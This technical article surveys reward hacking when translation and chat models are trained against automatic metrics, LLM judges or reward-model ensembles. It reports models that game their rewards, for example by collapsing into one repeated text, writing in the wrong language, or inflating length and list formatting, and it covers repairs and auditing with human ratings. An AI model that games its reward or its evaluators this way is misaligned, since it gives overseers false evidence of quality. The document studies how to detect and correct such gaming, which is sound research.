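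Tencent has also switched to LLM judges. *Hy-MT3* relies mainly on TransRubric, which averages the scores of two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with its reasoning mode on, comes first in TransRubric's general translation ranking, with 94.1 against 91.8 for Claude Opus 5.5. Under GEMBA with an OpenAI model as judge, Claude comes first with 83.3 and DeepSeek fourth with 82.7. The rankings may differ because DeepSeek was grading its own translations in TransRubric, or because the two metrics reward different qualities.

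## Can the reward be repaired?

A developer who finds that a metric overrates bad text can stop using it as a reward, or change the reward so that exploiting its flaws raises the score less. Training raises the score on the repaired reward whether or not the repair works, so each repair needs to be tested on a measure that training did not use.

### A charge for moving away from the starting model

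The KL penalty is a standard repair. Training uses the metric's score minus a charge:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ scales the penalty. The more likely a text has become since training began, the larger its penalty.

Suppose a metric gives ordinary translations 0.6 but gives one bad text 0.9, and the starting model writes that text once in a million outputs. If training has made the text 1,000 times as likely, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of 1,000 (about 6.9). With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.35 and the bad text's reward falls to 0.55. This is below the 0.6 for an ordinary translation, so training starts to make the bad text less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the penalty is 0.14 and the reward is still 0.76, so training keeps making the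 text more likely. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward writes the bad text about once in 2,500 outputs when $\beta$ is 0.05, and in about 77% of outputs when it is 0.02.

Even the larger penalty leaves the bad text about 400 times as common as it was at the start. The penalty depends on how much the text's probability has changed, not on whether the metric scores it wrongly, so an excellent translation that the starting model rarely wrote would be penalized just as much. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *Helping or Herding?*, noting that the penalty does not correct the reward's errors and that developers want a policy to change when the improvement is real.

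Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the same kind of set-up as Gao and colleagues, with a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. With a single smaller reward model, they needed a penalty with a $\beta$ of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimization, and this made the chatbot's final gold score much lower.

In a more recent translation experiment, the penalty hardly mattered. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, trained a translation model with GRPO and tried four values of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.05. The best score on chrF++, a metric not used in the reward, stayed between 51.03 and 51.23 for Basque and between 18.59 and 19.20 for Traditional Chinese. The highest Chinese score came from the run without a penalty. The researchers attribute the small effect to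 LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only a small set of added parameters, which by itself limits how far the policy can move.

These are the best scores for each setting, so they would not show a collapse later in training. Training did collapse for Tibetan in the same study. A 3,000-step run raised chrF++ by 3.01 points from a baseline of 23.37, but in a 10,000-step run the score fell below 2. The candidate translations had begun to receive almost identical rewards, and GRPO turned the tiny differences between them into large updates.

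Garg and colleagues also used a KL penalty for their customer support paraphrases. Their human evaluation did not include a model trained without the penalty, so it cannot show what the penalty contributed to the modest gain in ratings.

### Mixing in ordinary training

A KL penalty holds the policy near the starting model. Another option is to hold it near human writing, by continuing next-word training alongside the metric reward. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* tested this on the English-to-German model that had collapsed into hotel reviews when BLEURT was its only reward. The combined loss is

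$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{metric}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next-word}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the metric. The second term is large when the model gives a low probability to the words of the human translation. A model that writes the same hotel review for every sentence does exactly that, so the review becomes costly however highly BLEURT scores it.

As the researchers gave more weight to next-word training, the fall in the other metrics gradually disappeared. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* reports the best results with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, where the word-matching and embedding metrics held steady and the learned metrics rose.

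Early in the BLEURT-only run, before the collapse, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE had risen more than they did with the mixed loss, but BLEU and BERTScore had fallen. A team that trusted the learned metrics might therefore prefer to train on BLEURT alone and stop early. No one rated the translations, so it is unclear which version a reader would prefer.

People rated the news summarizer of Paulus, Xiong and Socher highest when it was trained on both ROUGE-L and next-word prediction, which is some evidence for mixed losses. However, the method needs human-written answers, so a team that chose a reference-free reward because it had no such answers cannot use it.

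### Combining different metrics

If two metrics make different mistakes, a text that scores too high on one will often score badly on the other. Training on BLEURT alone pushed the model's BERTScore below zero, so the hotel review should score low on a reward that includes both.

The same study tried two such combinations for English to German. With BLEURT and BERTScore together, BERTScore and BLEU stayed roughly level, while COMET and UniTE improved. With BLEURT and COMET together, COMET and UniTE rose by about 14.5%, slightly more than the 13% gain in COMET from training on COMET alone. The repetition also disappeared. With either combination, the output had the same entropy as the human translations, 11.55.

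The entropy figure is good evidence that the original failure was gone, but the evidence on quality is weaker. The second combination's reward included COMET, and UniTE is closely related to COMET. The two metrics are a better check on the first combination, because its reward included neither, but there are no human ratings for either combination.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used the average of two scores, CometKiwi and LaBSE, as their reward. LaBSE, a network that turns sentences in different languages into comparable vectors, was meant to catch fluent translations with the wrong meaning. The two scores had a correlation of 0.53 on 5,060 translations, so they overlapped only partly. After training, chrF++ rose for all 13 languages tested.

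The researchers then showed people 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages, without saying which translation came from the trained model. For Traditional Chinese, where chrF++ had risen by 3.94 points, people preferred the trained model in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where chrF++ had risen by between 0.41 and 1.98 points, people showed no significant preference. The original model was known to confuse Traditional with Simplified Chinese, so people may have preferred the trained model's Chinese partly because it used the correct script.

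These results show that the combined reward can improve translations. They don't show that combining the metrics prevented gaming, because Garcia-Estrada and colleagues did not train a model on either metric alone. The researchers suspect reward hacking in Yoruba, where the larger of their two models gained 0.12 points in chrF++ but lost 0.006 on a reference-based version of COMET.

### Ensembles of reward models

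A team can also train several copies of one reward model and combine their scores. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, which lowers the reward when the models disagree

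Suppose the five models score three answers as follows, with $\lambda$ at 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one, while the two cautious rules rank it below. No rule helps with the third answer, because there is no disagreement between the models to penalize.

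Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. When they kept the best of up to 12,500 answers, averaging the reward models' scores led to over-optimization, but the two cautious rules did not. All three methods improved the final gold score by about 75% over the average single reward model. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ eliminated it with no notable loss of quality, whereas preventing over-optimization with a single reward model had required a penalty 20 times as large.

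The gold model was not part of the reward, so this test uses an outside measure. But the gold model is still a reward model, and the five smaller models were trained on its labels. Coste and colleagues did not test whether people preferred the answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favorable conclusion. They suspected that reward models built from the same network would share too many errors, so they repeated the expensive initial training on general text five times, each with a different random seed. They then trained five reward models from each resulting network, giving 25 for each task and model size.

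The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference data, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two models from different first stages each picked the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a first stage agreed more, including on high scores for texts that the other models scored lower.

For Reddit summaries, the researchers used reward models to pick the best of many candidates, then measured how often a larger reward model rated that pick above an ordinary summary. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble of five from different pretraining runs. Because the larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data as the models it was evaluating, the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose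 language model that had not. The ensembles also did better in the PaLM 2 evaluation. After reinforcement learning, however, that evaluation showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from the starting model.

Several forms of gaming survived even in the more varied ensembles:

| Task | What the reward was meant to measure | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
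| Chatbot replies | Helpfulness | Used a list format in about 50% of replies, against about 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Quality | Doubled their length and copied longer passages |
| News summaries | Factual accuracy | Wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers |

All five reward models favored these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases like those in their training data, but far from that data they may all extrapolate the same pattern wrongly. For instance, if raters slightly preferred longer summaries, every member can learn that length is good, and none was trained on summaries long enough to correct this. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward texts unlike the training data, where agreement among the members is least informative.

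The compute that ensembles of reward models require makes their shared errors harder to fix. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes its own reward model, describes several kinds of ensemble that need less compute. Some use one shared network with several output layers, some use small LoRA adapters, and others average the parameters of several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues note that researchers had applied LoRA and averaging only to models with the same pretraining, which are the ones most likely to share errors.

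### Separate checks for known holes

A developer can find out which errors the metric misses and write checks for them, instead of relying on other scorers to catch them. *Mending the Holes* does this for translation with WALAR, a method that trains only on source-language text. Its main reward is the reference-free mode of MetricX, which overrated translations that were in the wrong language or contained invented clauses, and did not penalize omissions.

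WALAR adds two checks. A language-identification program, GlotLID, tests whether the output is in the requested language. If it isn't, the reward is −25, the worst possible MetricX score. Otherwise the reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{MetricX}}(x,y) + 20\, r_{\text{align}}(x,y)$$

The alignment score $r_{\text{align}}$ measures how well the words of the translation match those of the source. A multilingual network turns each word into a vector, and the program pairs words whose vectors are similar enough in both directions. If there are $a$ pairs, $m$ source words and $n$ words in the translation, the score combines precision and recall:

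$$P = \frac{a}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{a}{m}, \qquad r_{\text{align}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Invented words lower $P$, and omissions lower $R$. If a ten-word source and its ten-word translation have nine aligned word pairs, both fractions are 0.9 and the alignment score adds 18 points to the reward. If the model then appends five invented words, $P$ falls to 0.6 and the addition falls to 14.4. This loss of 3.6 points is large compared with the difference in the gymnastics example, where MetricX scored a translation with an invented clause only 0.31 points above one in the wrong language.

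The alignment check created a new loophole. It rewards translations that mix two languages, because words copied from the source match themselves very well, and GlotLID did not reliably catch these translations. The researchers therefore added another program that removes words in the wrong language before calculating the alignment score.

They tested the parts of the reward on LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter translation model. BLEU here is the multilingual version, and the first two score columns cover translation from seven representative languages.

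| Reward | BLEU | XCOMET | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.73 | 65.73 | 7.67% | 83 |
| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 | 92.43% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 3.96% | 79 |
| Full WALAR reward | 18.11 | 70.25 | 4.44% | 65 |

The human translations averaged 62 tokens. With the language check alone, XCOMET rose well above its starting value, but BLEU fell below its own. A team that reported only XCOMET would have stopped there, with a model that still added too much text. Adding the alignment score raised BLEU by almost six points and lowered XCOMET slightly.

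The main evaluation covers 1,414 pairs of languages. The measures differ in how far they overlap with the reward:

| Measure | Before | After | Overlap with WALAR's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX, comparing with references | −7.42 | −5.40 | Same network and same language check |
| XCOMET | 64.97 | 71.34 | Related metric and same language check |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 57.25 | 67.03 | Same language check |
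| BLEU | 17.27 | 19.49 | Not in the reward, but used to choose settings |

Any output that GlotLID labels as the wrong language gets the minimum score on the first three measures. About 17% of the starting model's translations into Swahili failed this check, and almost none did after training. Writing in the right language is a real improvement, but GlotLID's mistakes would affect both the reward and the evaluation. The researchers also used BLEU during development to select language pairs for training and to set the weight of 20 on the alignment score.

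People also compared the two models' translations, shown in random order. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the WALAR-trained model in 42% of cases and the original model in about 24%, with 34% ties. For English to Kannada, they preferred the WALAR-trained model in 51% and the original in about 10%, with 39% ties. This is the best evidence for WALAR because none of WALAR's checks affected the verdicts, but it covers only two of the 1,414 language pairs.

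A further comparison suggests that some of the metric gain may still be inflated. The researchers sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward, and used these for ordinary next-word training. This achieved about 70% of the full reinforcement learning method's gain in BLEU but only about 36% of its gain in MetricX. Reinforcement learning added proportionally more on MetricX, the metric it was optimizing. The model could be gaming MetricX, or BLEU could be missing improvements in meaning.

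The weight on the alignment score also has to be chosen carefully. On validation data, raising it from 0 to 20 increased BLEU from 12.88 to 19.71, but MetricX got worse. At 25, BLEU fell to 16.66, and XCOMET and MetricX reached their worst values. *Mending the Holes* does not explain the drop, but with enough weight the policy may have started to exploit the alignment score instead.

### A rubric for an LLM judge

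WALAR's checks are separate programs, whereas with a rubric, one LLM judge scores several named qualities. Tencent's *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes using GRPO and such a judge to train translation models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. The judge scored accuracy, fluency, consistency, cultural appropriateness and readability, each with its own scoring standard and weight, and the weighted scores made up the reward.

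A rubric makes it harder for a judge to overlook an aspect of quality. A judge that has to score accuracy separately from fluency is less likely to miss that a smooth translation omits a sentence. But one model gives all five scores, so a bias toward a certain style could raise all of them. In that respect, a rubric resembles an ensemble whose members make the same errors.

Tencent evaluated the models with XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi, and used neither in the new reward. This separates training from evaluation more than with the previous model, Hunyuan-MT, which Tencent had trained with XCOMET-XXL as a reward. The separation is incomplete because the early training stages followed the Hunyuan-MT method, which used CometKiwi to filter the data.

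On the WMT25 test set, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.616 on XCOMET-XXL, compared with 0.602 for its predecessor and 0.551 for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The predecessor also outscored Gemini, although WMT25's human raters had placed it below an earlier Gemini model in most languages. The new model's lead over Gemini is therefore doubtful evidence of better translations.

Tencent also had experts rate translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 4. Of Tencent's models, they rated only the smaller one, which averaged 2.74, compared with 2.69 for Microsoft's translator and 2.34 for Google's. The ratings were not part of the reward, and they show that the finished system is competitive with commercial translators. They do not show whether the rubric contributed to this result, because the smaller model had also learned by imitating the larger one, and Tencent did not report results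 for the same model trained without the rubric or with the old reward.

### Is it enough to make gaming harder?

A developer can write a check only for a failure that someone has noticed or predicted, which limits these repairs in general and WALAR most directly. PUP's thresholds blocked the shortcuts its designers had thought of but still let near-copies earn a high reward, and developers who rewarded variety had to add penalties when models began mixing languages. Combined metrics and ensembles don't require a list of failures, but they cannot correct an error that all their members share.

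Supporters of repair can reply that a reward can work even if it still overrates some texts, as long as the policy doesn't find them before training ends. Suppose a run samples 200,000 texts. If the starting model produces a certain overrated text once in 10,000 outputs, the text will appear about 20 times, and training can begin to reinforce it. If the model produces it once in a million outputs, the chance that it appears at all is about 18%. Correcting the reward for the more common overrated texts could therefore be enough for that run.

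This calculation assumes that the policy does not change. In practice, training may reward texts that the metric slightly overrates, which can move the policy step by step toward texts that the starting model would almost never have written. A KL penalty or a mixed loss helps by slowing this movement, though neither corrects the metric.

The experiments give the reply some support. Coste and colleagues prevented over-optimization over 3,000 steps, and people preferred WALAR's translations at the end of its training. Garg and colleagues trained for only 400 steps with eight samples each, which may have left little time for severe gaming. A test after 3,000 steps would have missed the later collapse in the Tibetan run, so such results don't rule out a collapse in longer training.

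The number of steps is also not a reliable measure of how far a run has optimized the reward. Coste and colleagues had to double their runs to 6,000 steps for their largest reward models because the policy improved more slowly. Failures can also depend on the starting model. The model that learned from MetricX to print every translation twice had 0.5 billion parameters, and the researchers did not see this failure in their 8-billion-parameter models. A team that changes the model or trains for longer therefore has to test the repaired reward again.

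## Does a second metric or a human sample give a trustworthy score?

Developers usually test a repaired reward with a second metric. They can also combine a metric with a small number of human ratings, which gives a score that is accurate on average even if the metric is badly biased.

### What agreement between two metrics means

In the best-of-20 example, a second metric scores the winners at 1.32, their true quality, if its errors are independent of the first metric's, but at 1.98 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In practice, a team can observe how closely the two metrics' scores agree, but not the errors themselves.

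If the scores are $Q + e_1$ and $Q + e_2$, where the errors have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the correlation between the scores is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Q) + \rho\,\text{Var}(e)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

With both variances at 1, as in the example, the two metrics correlate at 0.5 if their errors are independent and at 0.75 if their errors correlate at 0.5. The winners' expected score on the second metric is their score on the first times the correlation between the metrics, which is 2.64 × 0.75 = 1.98 when the errors correlate at 0.5.

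A correlation of 0.75 is realistic. Pombal and colleagues measured 0.752 between COMET and BLEURT on English-to-Chinese translations. By itself, though, this figure doesn't show that two metrics share errors, because two more accurate metrics with independent errors could agree just as closely:

| | Shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of each metric | 1 | 1/3 |
| Correlation between the errors | 0.5 | 0 |
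| Correlation between the two metrics | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of each metric with true quality | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Winners' score on the first metric | 2.64 | 2.16 |
| Winners' score on the second metric | 1.98 | 1.62 |
| Winners' true quality | 1.32 | 1.62 |

The second metric is exactly right in one column and 50% too high in the other. We can distinguish the two cases only by the correlation with true quality, which we need human ratings to estimate. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the metrics equals the product of their correlations with quality (0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.75). A higher correlation between the metrics means they share some of their errors.

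Real translation metrics are closer to the first column. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) found that no single metric had a rank correlation above 0.34 with human scores for individual translations. Noise in the human scores lowers these correlations, but 0.34 is still far below 0.87.

Adding more metrics of the same kind doesn't help. If five metrics each give 1.98, their average is also 1.98.

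### Nine metrics on the same translations

Pombal and colleagues tested how far interference spreads from one metric to others. They translated between English and German and between English and Chinese, and scored every system with nine metrics: BLEU, chrF, COMET, BLEURT, CometKiwi, and the reference-based and reference-free modes of XCOMET and MetricX.

The first experiment compared copies of a small language model trained on examples chosen by CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX with a copy trained on random examples. For English to Chinese, each metric gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection, so it is hard to say which metric chose the best data. But choosing data by metric seemed to help, since 25 of the 27 scores for the three models trained on metric-chosen data were better than the random model's.

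The English-to-German results were less reassuring. Selecting examples with XCOMET instead of at random raised the model's XCOMET score from 62.3 to 64.9, but lowered COMET from 69.3 to 65.5, BLEU from 21.0 to 16.2 and chrF from 50.8 to 39.6. A team that filtered its data with XCOMET's reference-free mode and evaluated only with its reference-based mode would have reported a gain.

The second experiment used MBR decoding. A 7-billion-parameter translation model, Tower-v2, wrote 20 candidates for each sentence, and one metric chose among them. The baseline was the model's greedy output. These are the English-to-Chinese scores:

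| How the system chose a translation | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Choosing translations by their COMET scores also raised three other learned metrics, but lowered chrF by about 3.5 points. BLEURT fell slightly in this translation direction but rose in the other three, so checking with it would usually have confirmed the gain.

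These averages don't show whether COMET overrated the translations or chrF missed improvements in meaning. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at individual sentences. For comparison, they also scored the greedy outputs of the 7-billion-parameter model against those of a 70-billion-parameter version, since no metric had influenced either set. Between these two sets, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of sentences. When COMET was used to choose the translations, they moved together for about 63%, but for roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Using BLEURT to choose the translations distorted COMET in a similar way, but less strongly.

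The next comparison was between COMET and human scores from WMT24. It used the larger Tower-v2 model with COMET-based MBR decoding, and GPT-4 as the ordinary system. The same distortion appeared, so it wasn't limited to chrF.

LLM judges behaved similarly in a test on Chinese-to-English translation. Selecting translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06 and that of a second judge, InstructScore, slightly, from −6.07 to −5.99. COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with InstructScore also raised both judges' scores and lowered COMET and chrF. In either case, a team that evaluated with the other judge would have reported an improvement.

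None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, which could well distort scores more. Pombal and colleagues leave training on preferences to future work and say there isn't enough human evaluation data for such studies.

### Predicting what the score should have been

If interference breaks the usual relationship between metrics, a team could learn that relationship from unaffected systems and use it to correct the score. Pombal and colleagues' method, MintAdjust, does this without human ratings. To correct COMET, it works as follows:

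1. Collect translations from one or more systems that COMET did not influence.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
4. Score the optimized system's translations with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

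Suppose a translation scores 90 on COMET, but ordinary translations with similar scores on the other metrics average 86 on COMET. MintAdjust would give it a score of about 86.

Pombal and colleagues tested the method on 11 language pairs from WMT24, using human rankings as the standard. They compared Tower-v2 with every other system, and then with three strong competitors: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 when a metric separates two systems with the same statistical confidence as the human scores do.

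| Scoring method | Against all systems | Against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET (the interfering metric) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching to another metric did not improve on COMET, even though COMET had chosen Tower-v2's translations. The metric that differed most from COMET, chrF, was by far the worst. MintAdjust tied with COMET overall and did slightly better against strong systems, but about 60% of that gain came from Japanese to Chinese, and six of the 11 language pairs showed no change.

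Interference also distorts the other metrics, which limits the method. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the distortion to be weaker and to partly cancel out across several metrics. Accuracy against all systems reached 0.866 when they used only reference-based metrics and trained on translations from all the other systems. But that was the best of 18 versions compared on the same test data, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy on new data.

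### Choosing outputs with several metrics

Kovacs and colleagues tried to improve the selection itself. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidate translations of each sentence, then chose among them using single metrics and combinations of metrics. For each of six language pairs, people marked the errors in translations of 400 passages, and the same person judged every version of a passage.

People generally rated translations chosen with a single metric no better than the greedy output. In four cases, people rated them significantly worse, although other learned metrics scored them significantly better. For example, people rated translations chosen with MetricX's reference-free mode below the greedy output, but six learned metrics scored them higher. Those six were MetricX's reference-based mode and five metrics from the COMET family.

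In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies in Chinese that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. Selecting by either MetricX or XCOMET gave a fluent translation that wrongly said the item was not in stock. COMET and CometKiwi scored it below the correct greedy translation.

The best method ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and kept the one with the best average rank. It combined learned metrics such as MetricX, COMET and BLEURT with word-matching ones such as chrF. People rated its translations significantly better than the greedy output, and rated them the best of any method tested in five of the six language pairs.

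The best-of-20 example roughly shows why this works. Choosing by the average of two metrics raises the winners' true quality from 1.32 to 1.41 if the correlation between the metrics' errors is 0.5, and to 1.52 if the errors are independent. The winners' average score is still too high in both cases. Each metric used to choose the translations can also no longer serve as a held-out metric, so a team that follows this advice has fewer ways to check the result. Kovacs and colleagues leave the automatic evaluation of such systems as an open problem and advise human evaluation where possible.

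### Correcting a metric with a few human ratings

A metric doesn't have to be unbiased to be useful in an evaluation. If people rate a random sample of a system's outputs, the sample shows how far the metric overrates that system on average, and the team can subtract the difference:

$$\hat{q} = \bar{M}_{\text{all}} + \big(\bar{H}_{\text{rated}} - \bar{M}_{\text{rated}}\big)$$

Here $\bar{M}_{\text{all}}$ is the average metric score over all outputs, and $\bar{H}_{\text{rated}}$ and $\bar{M}_{\text{rated}}$ are the average human and metric scores for the rated sample. Over many random samples, $\bar{M}_{\text{rated}}$ averages to $\bar{M}_{\text{all}}$, so the two cancel and leave the average human score. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that when an LLM judge marks answers as right or wrong,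 the estimate is unbiased for any sample size.

Suppose a system trained on a metric translates 2,000 sentences, and the metric scores the translations 84.0 out of 100 on average. People rate a random 100 of them at 75.5 on average, while the metric scores the same 100 at 85.5. The metric therefore overrates the sample by 10.0 points, so the estimated average human rating for all 2,000 is 84.0 − 10.0 = 74.0.

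The human average of 75.5 probably overstates the quality of the full set slightly. The metric score was 1.5 points higher on the sample than on the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better translations. The estimate adjusts for this difference.

With a poor metric, however, this adjustment can add more noise than it removes. The usual solution is to apply only part of it:

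$$\hat{q} = \bar{H}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{M}_{\text{all}} - \bar{M}_{\text{rated}}\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(H, M)}{\text{Var}(M)}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 gives the human average alone. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 for the human scores and 15 for the metric scores, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Then $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the estimate is 74.3, with a standard error of about 1.6, compared with 2.0 for the human average. Without the metric, a standard error of 1.6 would take about 156 human ratings instead of 100, so using the metric takes 36% fewer ratings, a reduction equal to the square of the correlation.

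Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, introduced this kind of correction to the evaluation of generated text. They also allowed for disagreement among raters. With $n$ ratings, the variance of their estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2\,(1 - \rho^2) + \sigma_a^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is how much true quality varies between outputs, $\sigma_a^2$ is the noise in a single rating, and $\rho$ is now the correlation between the metric and true quality. They proved that no unbiased method using the same metric can guarantee a lower variance.

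The metric reduces only the variance that comes from real differences in quality, not the variance from rater noise. If the two variances are equal, as they nearly were in several of the rating tasks studied, even a perfect metric can only halve the number of ratings needed. The metrics available in 2018 reduced it by just 7% to 13%. Better rating tasks also help. When people edited a summary to improve it instead of scoring it from 1 to 3, the ratio of rater noise to real differences in quality fell to about a third of its previous level.

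### Why the ratings must come from the optimized system

Ratings of a team's earlier systems can't replace the new sample, because the correction depends on the metric's average error on a particular set of outputs, and optimization changes that error. In the best-of-20 example, the metric's average error on ordinary candidates is zero, so a correction based on them would leave the winners' score at 2.64. If accurate raters scored 100 randomly chosen winners instead, the estimate would be about 1.32, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14.

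Optimization also makes the metric less useful for reducing the number of human ratings needed. In this example, its correlation with quality is 0.71 before selection, so using the metric saves half the ratings. Among the selected outputs, the correlation is 0.46 and the saving is only about a fifth. The estimate remains unbiased.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when two systems share one correction. The paper studies an older method that estimates how often a judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones, then uses these rates to estimate true accuracy from the judge's scores. The sum of the two rates minus 1 is called Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

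The method divides by $J$, so a small $J$ magnifies any error in the rates. When $J$ is 0.1, an error of 0.02 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.2 in the estimated accuracy. Fiedler used two LLM judges to mark answers to biology questions from a standard benchmark. For one judge, $J$ was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with the same rates put the worse model ahead with high confidence. A prediction-powered correction avoids this error because it uses separate ratings for each model.

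The sample also has to be random. If a team rates only the outputs that look suspicious, it will overestimate the metric's error. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier ratings. It develops a method for ranking models when earlier results determine which models people compare next.

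### Comparing two systems

Someone who has trained on a metric usually wants to know whether the new model is better than the old one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the correction to that question. For each input, the formula uses the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their metric scores instead of single scores.

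They tested this on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024 in which people had rated every output. They hid most of the ratings, estimated the difference between two systems from 20 to 200 rated inputs and 800 unrated ones, and compared the estimate with the true difference. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting.

With an LLM judge's scores alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the human correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than with human ratings alone. MetricX narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU did.

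When there are many unrated outputs, the share of human ratings that a metric saves is approximately the square of the correlation between the human and metric differences. A 40% saving therefore requires a correlation of about 0.63. Because the correlation is squared, even a metric whose differences tend to run opposite to the human ones can save ratings, as long as they do so consistently.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi also found that people should rate both systems on the same inputs, because using different inputs increased the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. With small samples, the standard significance test could report a difference too often when none existed. They suggest a permutation test instead, which randomly swaps the two systems' scores many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

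All six datasets are from translation competitions, and none isolates the effect of training on a metric. The correction should still be unbiased for a system trained on the metric, but it could save fewer human ratings. It also treats human scores as the truth, so any mistakes the raters consistently make will remain in the result.

### How to audit a result

These findings suggest a procedure for checking a training run or a paper:

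1. List every place where a metric influenced the system, including data filtering, the reward, the choice of settings and checkpoints, and the choice of outputs. For each reported metric, check whether it or a close relative is on the list.
2. For each input, plot the change in the reward metric against the change in a very different metric, such as chrF. Make the same plot for two systems that no metric influenced, since some disagreement is normal.
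3. Read the most frequent outputs, the ones with the highest rewards, and those for which the two metrics disagree most.
4. Draw a separate random sample of inputs and have people rate both systems' outputs for them, in shuffled order and without knowing which system wrote which.
5. Use the ratings to correct the metric's estimate of the difference, and report the margin of error.

Disagreement between the metrics doesn't prove gaming, so the second step needs care. In Pombal and colleagues' comparison of two greedy systems, COMET and chrF disagreed on up to 30% of sentences. One warning sign is a reward metric that tends to rise even where the other metric doesn't change.

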